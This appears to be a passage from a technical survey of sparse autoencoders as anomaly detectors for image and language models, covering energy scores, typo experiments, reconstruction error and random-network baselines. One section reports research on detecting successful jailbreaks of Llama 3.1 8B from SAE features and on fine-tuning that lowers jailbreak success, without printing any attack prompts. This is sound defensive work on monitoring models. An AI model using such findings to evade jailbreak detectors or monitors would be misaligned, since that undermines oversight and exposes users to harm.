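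An SAE code with 16,384 dimensions can't be plotted directly. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used UMAP to plot SAE codes from an image classifier. In the middle layers, corrupted images lay apart from normal ones and clustered by type of corruption. In the final layer, most corrupted images overlapped with normal ones. The map is useful, but it has the usual distortions of a UMAP plot. The SAE also provides features that can be labelled. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label them and judge whether the active ones fitted each image. The labels fitted normal images more often than unfamiliar ones, so they can give a person some idea of why an image was flagged.

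The anomaly detector uses cosine similarity instead of reconstruction error. It compares an image's SAE code with the average code of the class the classifier predicts, then averages the similarity over layers. Across eight datasets of unfamiliar images, its average AUROC was 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. For a convolutional network, its average was 0.896, slightly above the best existing method's 0.893.

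### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, proposed a score for language models that does include reconstruction error. They expect an unfamiliar input to have a large error, to need many features, or both. Their energy score adds the two:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of about 4.6, and one active on 0.01% has a weight of about 9.2. A feature active on more than half of examples has a negative weight and lowers the score.

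The feature term can catch anomalies that reconstruction error misses. In the earlier example, normal inputs activate either of two units but never both, so the vector (5, 5) is anomalous. An SAE with one feature per unit reproduces it just as a linear autoencoder does, apart from the shrinkage. But if each feature is active on 1% of the training data, the feature term is about 23 for the normal input (5, 0) and 46 for (5, 5). The term depends on the strength of the features as well as their number, so it is also 46 for (10, 0). It can therefore also detect an unusually large activation along a familiar direction, which a linear decoder reproduces without error.

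### Misspelt text

Text that is certainly unfamiliar to a large language model is hard to find, so Suresh and colleagues first trained a small GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that were written by GPT-4 and contain almost no spelling mistakes. The model processed the stories one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. The researchers put typos into a chosen share of the words and counted the distinct SAE features that were active anywhere in a story. With a typo in every word, the count in layer 6 was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

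Part of the increase may come from counting over whole stories. Misspelt text contains a greater variety of letter combinations, so more distinct features can appear in a story even if no single token needs more of them. The energy score doesn't have this problem, since Suresh and colleagues averaged it over each text. It also rose with changes in style:

| Text given to the small GPT-2 | Mean energy score, layer 6 |
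|---|---|
| Clean TinyStories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| TinyStories, typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

They then compared the score with simpler ones at telling clean stories from misspelt ones:

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

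The energy score modestly outperforms Mahalanobis distance when typos are rare, and both work almost perfectly when typos are common. At 20% typos the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so combining them might work better than using either alone.

In an appendix, Suresh and colleagues test thresholds on the easier task. An alarm set two standard deviations above the mean energy of clean text passed 97.7% of clean samples and flagged 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of their words. At three standard deviations, it flagged only 88.6% of the samples with typos. They note that the best threshold depends on the type and intensity of the change, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

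### Llama and jailbreaks

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker. Suresh and colleagues used an existing SAE with 65,536 features, fitted to layer 19. Typos in 80% of the words raised the mean energy of TinyStories text from 771.8 to 858.9, but the energies of text with and without typos overlapped more than in the small GPT-2. They suggest this is because Llama had already seen many typos in training. Even so, typos in only 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose with the number of typos.

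To study jailbreaks, the researchers ran 9,938 adversarial prompts on Llama, of which 4,571 succeeded. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success. At the final token, successful prompts activated 10.2 of these features on average, and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference was expected because the features were chosen for their correlation with success. Successful prompts also activated more features overall, which is better evidence of a difference.

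A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal values, used the count of additional features to separate jailbreaks that worked from jailbreaks that failed. It classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with 54% for labelling every prompt unsuccessful. This task is harder than telling jailbreaks from ordinary requests, but 68% accuracy is too low for an alarm.

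The features were more useful for changing the model. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths close to the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU hardly changed and refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 3.5% to 3.0%. This suggests that the features, or something that changes with them, affect whether the model complies. The fine-tuning required labelled examples of successful attacks, so it isn't a test of anomaly detection.

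### How much comes from reconstruction error

Suresh and colleagues' formula and averages suggest that the features account for nearly all of the energy score, though the paper doesn't report the score's two parts separately. The error term is divided by the median error, so it is about 1 for a typical training activation, while the mean energy of clean text is 527.9. The feature term must therefore supply almost all of it, unless a few activations have errors so large that the mean error is far above the median. Typos in half the words raised the score by 40.8. Reconstruction error could explain that increase only if the average error rose by about 41 times the median.

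This conflicts with Suresh and colleagues' statement that the scaling puts both parts on a similar scale, so their code may differ from the printed formula. They report higher reconstruction errors on misspelt text, Shakespeare and poetry, but give no figures. The jailbreak classifier used only feature counts. None of these results is therefore good evidence that reconstruction error can detect anomalies. The counts also can't be used with a top-k SAE, which fixes the number of active features, so they used only SAEs with the penalty.

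Chen and colleagues tested a detector that scores inputs by SAE reconstruction error alone. They trained an SAE on safe inputs and grouped the inputs into clusters with similar codes. For each cluster, they learned which features to keep and slightly adjusted the encoder and decoder. The detector assigns a new input to the nearest cluster and scores it by the reconstruction error when only that cluster's features are available. An unusual combination of features therefore produces an error. In the example with two units, (5, 5) would be assigned to one of the two clusters, lose the other cluster's feature and have a squared error of about 25.

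The other detector measures how far an input's features are from the average of its cluster. The table compares both detectors with Mahalanobis distance on the same unsafe inputs as before.

| Subject model | SAE reconstruction error | SAE feature distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
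| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.856 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.762 | 0.756 |

Reconstruction error clearly outperforms Mahalanobis distance on two models, and its AUROC is within 0.004 of Mahalanobis distance's on the other four. Averaged over the five larger models, reconstruction error has an AUROC of 0.910, slightly above the Gaussian mixture's 0.903. The mixture also sorts inputs into groups but uses no SAE. Much of the gain over Mahalanobis distance may therefore come from the grouping.

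### The missing feature

An SAE can learn a feature for an anomaly only if the anomaly was in its training data. This is a serious objection to using SAEs as detectors, because a trusted training set deliberately excludes anomalies. The feature labels would then describe a new kind of misbehaviour only in terms of what was in the trusted set.

If an SAE's dictionary lacks an important feature, the SAE should reconstruct activations containing that feature unusually badly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses this idea to extend an SAE to a new subject area, by training a second SAE to predict the first one's reconstruction error. Training the second SAE requires plenty of text from the new area, whereas an anomaly detector has to work on the first example.

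But an SAE can also reconstruct an activation from the wrong features. An SAE whose dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the new direction (0.6, 0.8) almost exactly by combining them, but it can't rebuild (−1, 0), because feature strengths are never negative. How much error a missing feature causes therefore depends on its direction, and a dictionary with far more features than dimensions leaves few directions uncovered.

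Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of SAE on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each example combined about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth type, the top-k SAE, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

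One way to avoid the missing feature is to train the SAE on all available data, including untrusted data that may contain anomalies, and use the trusted set only to learn which features are normal. Johnston and colleagues tried something close to this, with SAEs fitted to the original model rather than the fine-tuned one. Their count of newly active features performed much like Mahalanobis distance. Anomalies may also activate familiar features in unfamiliar combinations, which may be easier to notice among sparse features than in the raw activations.

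It is an open question whether sparsity helps when the anomaly score is the reconstruction error alone. The features then only limit what the autoencoder can reproduce, which a narrow latent space also does. If no suitable SAE already exists, an ordinary autoencoder is probably easier to train. A narrow autoencoder discards whatever lies off a low-dimensional surface, while an SAE discards whatever a few dictionary features can't express. Which works better for anomaly detection depends on how the subject model's activations are structured and which anomalies matter. Answering the question would require fitting an SAE and a dense autoencoder to the same trusted activations and comparing them using only reconstruction error.

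### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 is substantial and partly predictable on ordinary text. An alarm based on that error also needs it to be small and irregular on normal inputs. Across SAEs of many sizes, a linear function of the activation vector explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared size, except in the earliest and latest layers. Another linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

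A token can therefore have a large error simply because it is of a kind that SAEs always reconstruct badly. The errors also depend on position. Early tokens are easier to reconstruct, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. One could subtract the predicted error and score only the remainder. If the formula explains 90% of the variance on normal text, the standard deviation of the remainder is about a third of the original, so an extra error of one original standard deviation would equal more than three standard deviations of the remainder. But the formula might also predict the large error of an anomaly, and subtracting it would then remove the signal.

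Engels and colleagues split the SAE's reconstruction error into a part that is a linear function of the activation and a nonlinear remainder. They argue that the linear part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size however wide the SAE was, so scaling alone may never remove it. Both parts affected the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

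*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose ones, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. This is a reason to fit an SAE to the detector's own trusted set, because smaller errors on normal inputs would make an unusual error easier to see. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, such as unexplained variance and the share of a model's computation that passes through error terms, so the percentages can't be compared. It also describes the origin of the error that remains in very large SAEs as unresolved.

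The usual measure of reconstruction can hide most of the error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and found that, in the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component. The cause is a few extremely large activations. If w is that component's share of the variance, the unexplained share U of the total is

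U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ is the unexplained share along the first component and U₂ is the unexplained share of everything else. The SAEs reproduced the first component almost perfectly, so U₁ was close to zero. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained. A VAE with a single latent dimension could get a similarly impressive total on such a layer, and its code would contain almost nothing about the content of the text.

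Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough to avoid this. It reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was still 99.7%. Delisle and Tan instead removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models tested. The same step would be easy to add to an activation VAE.

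### Features from random networks

Labels are the SAE's main advantage over a VAE, but features can look meaningful even if the subject model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then judged whether the tokens marked in other texts fit the description. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random and trained networks scored about equally well. Scores fell to near chance when random noise replaced the inputs, so the structure in the features probably came from the text.

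Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. A good interpretability score can't distinguish the two kinds of feature, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with randomised models.

Randomness in the SAE also lowers the scores only slightly. Korznikov and colleagues fixed some parts of their SAEs at random values, or kept them close to random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that in five of their models, on average, at least 43 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Retraining the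 SAE could therefore change the explanation of an alarm.

This problem affects the energy score less, because the score doesn't depend on any particular feature being meaningful. Suresh and colleagues repeated the typo experiment with three other random starts for the SAE and got nearly identical distributions of scores. They don't report the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, where typos might also increase the number of active features because they change the input. If the increase were the same 30%, it would reflect the misspelt text rather than anything the model had learned.
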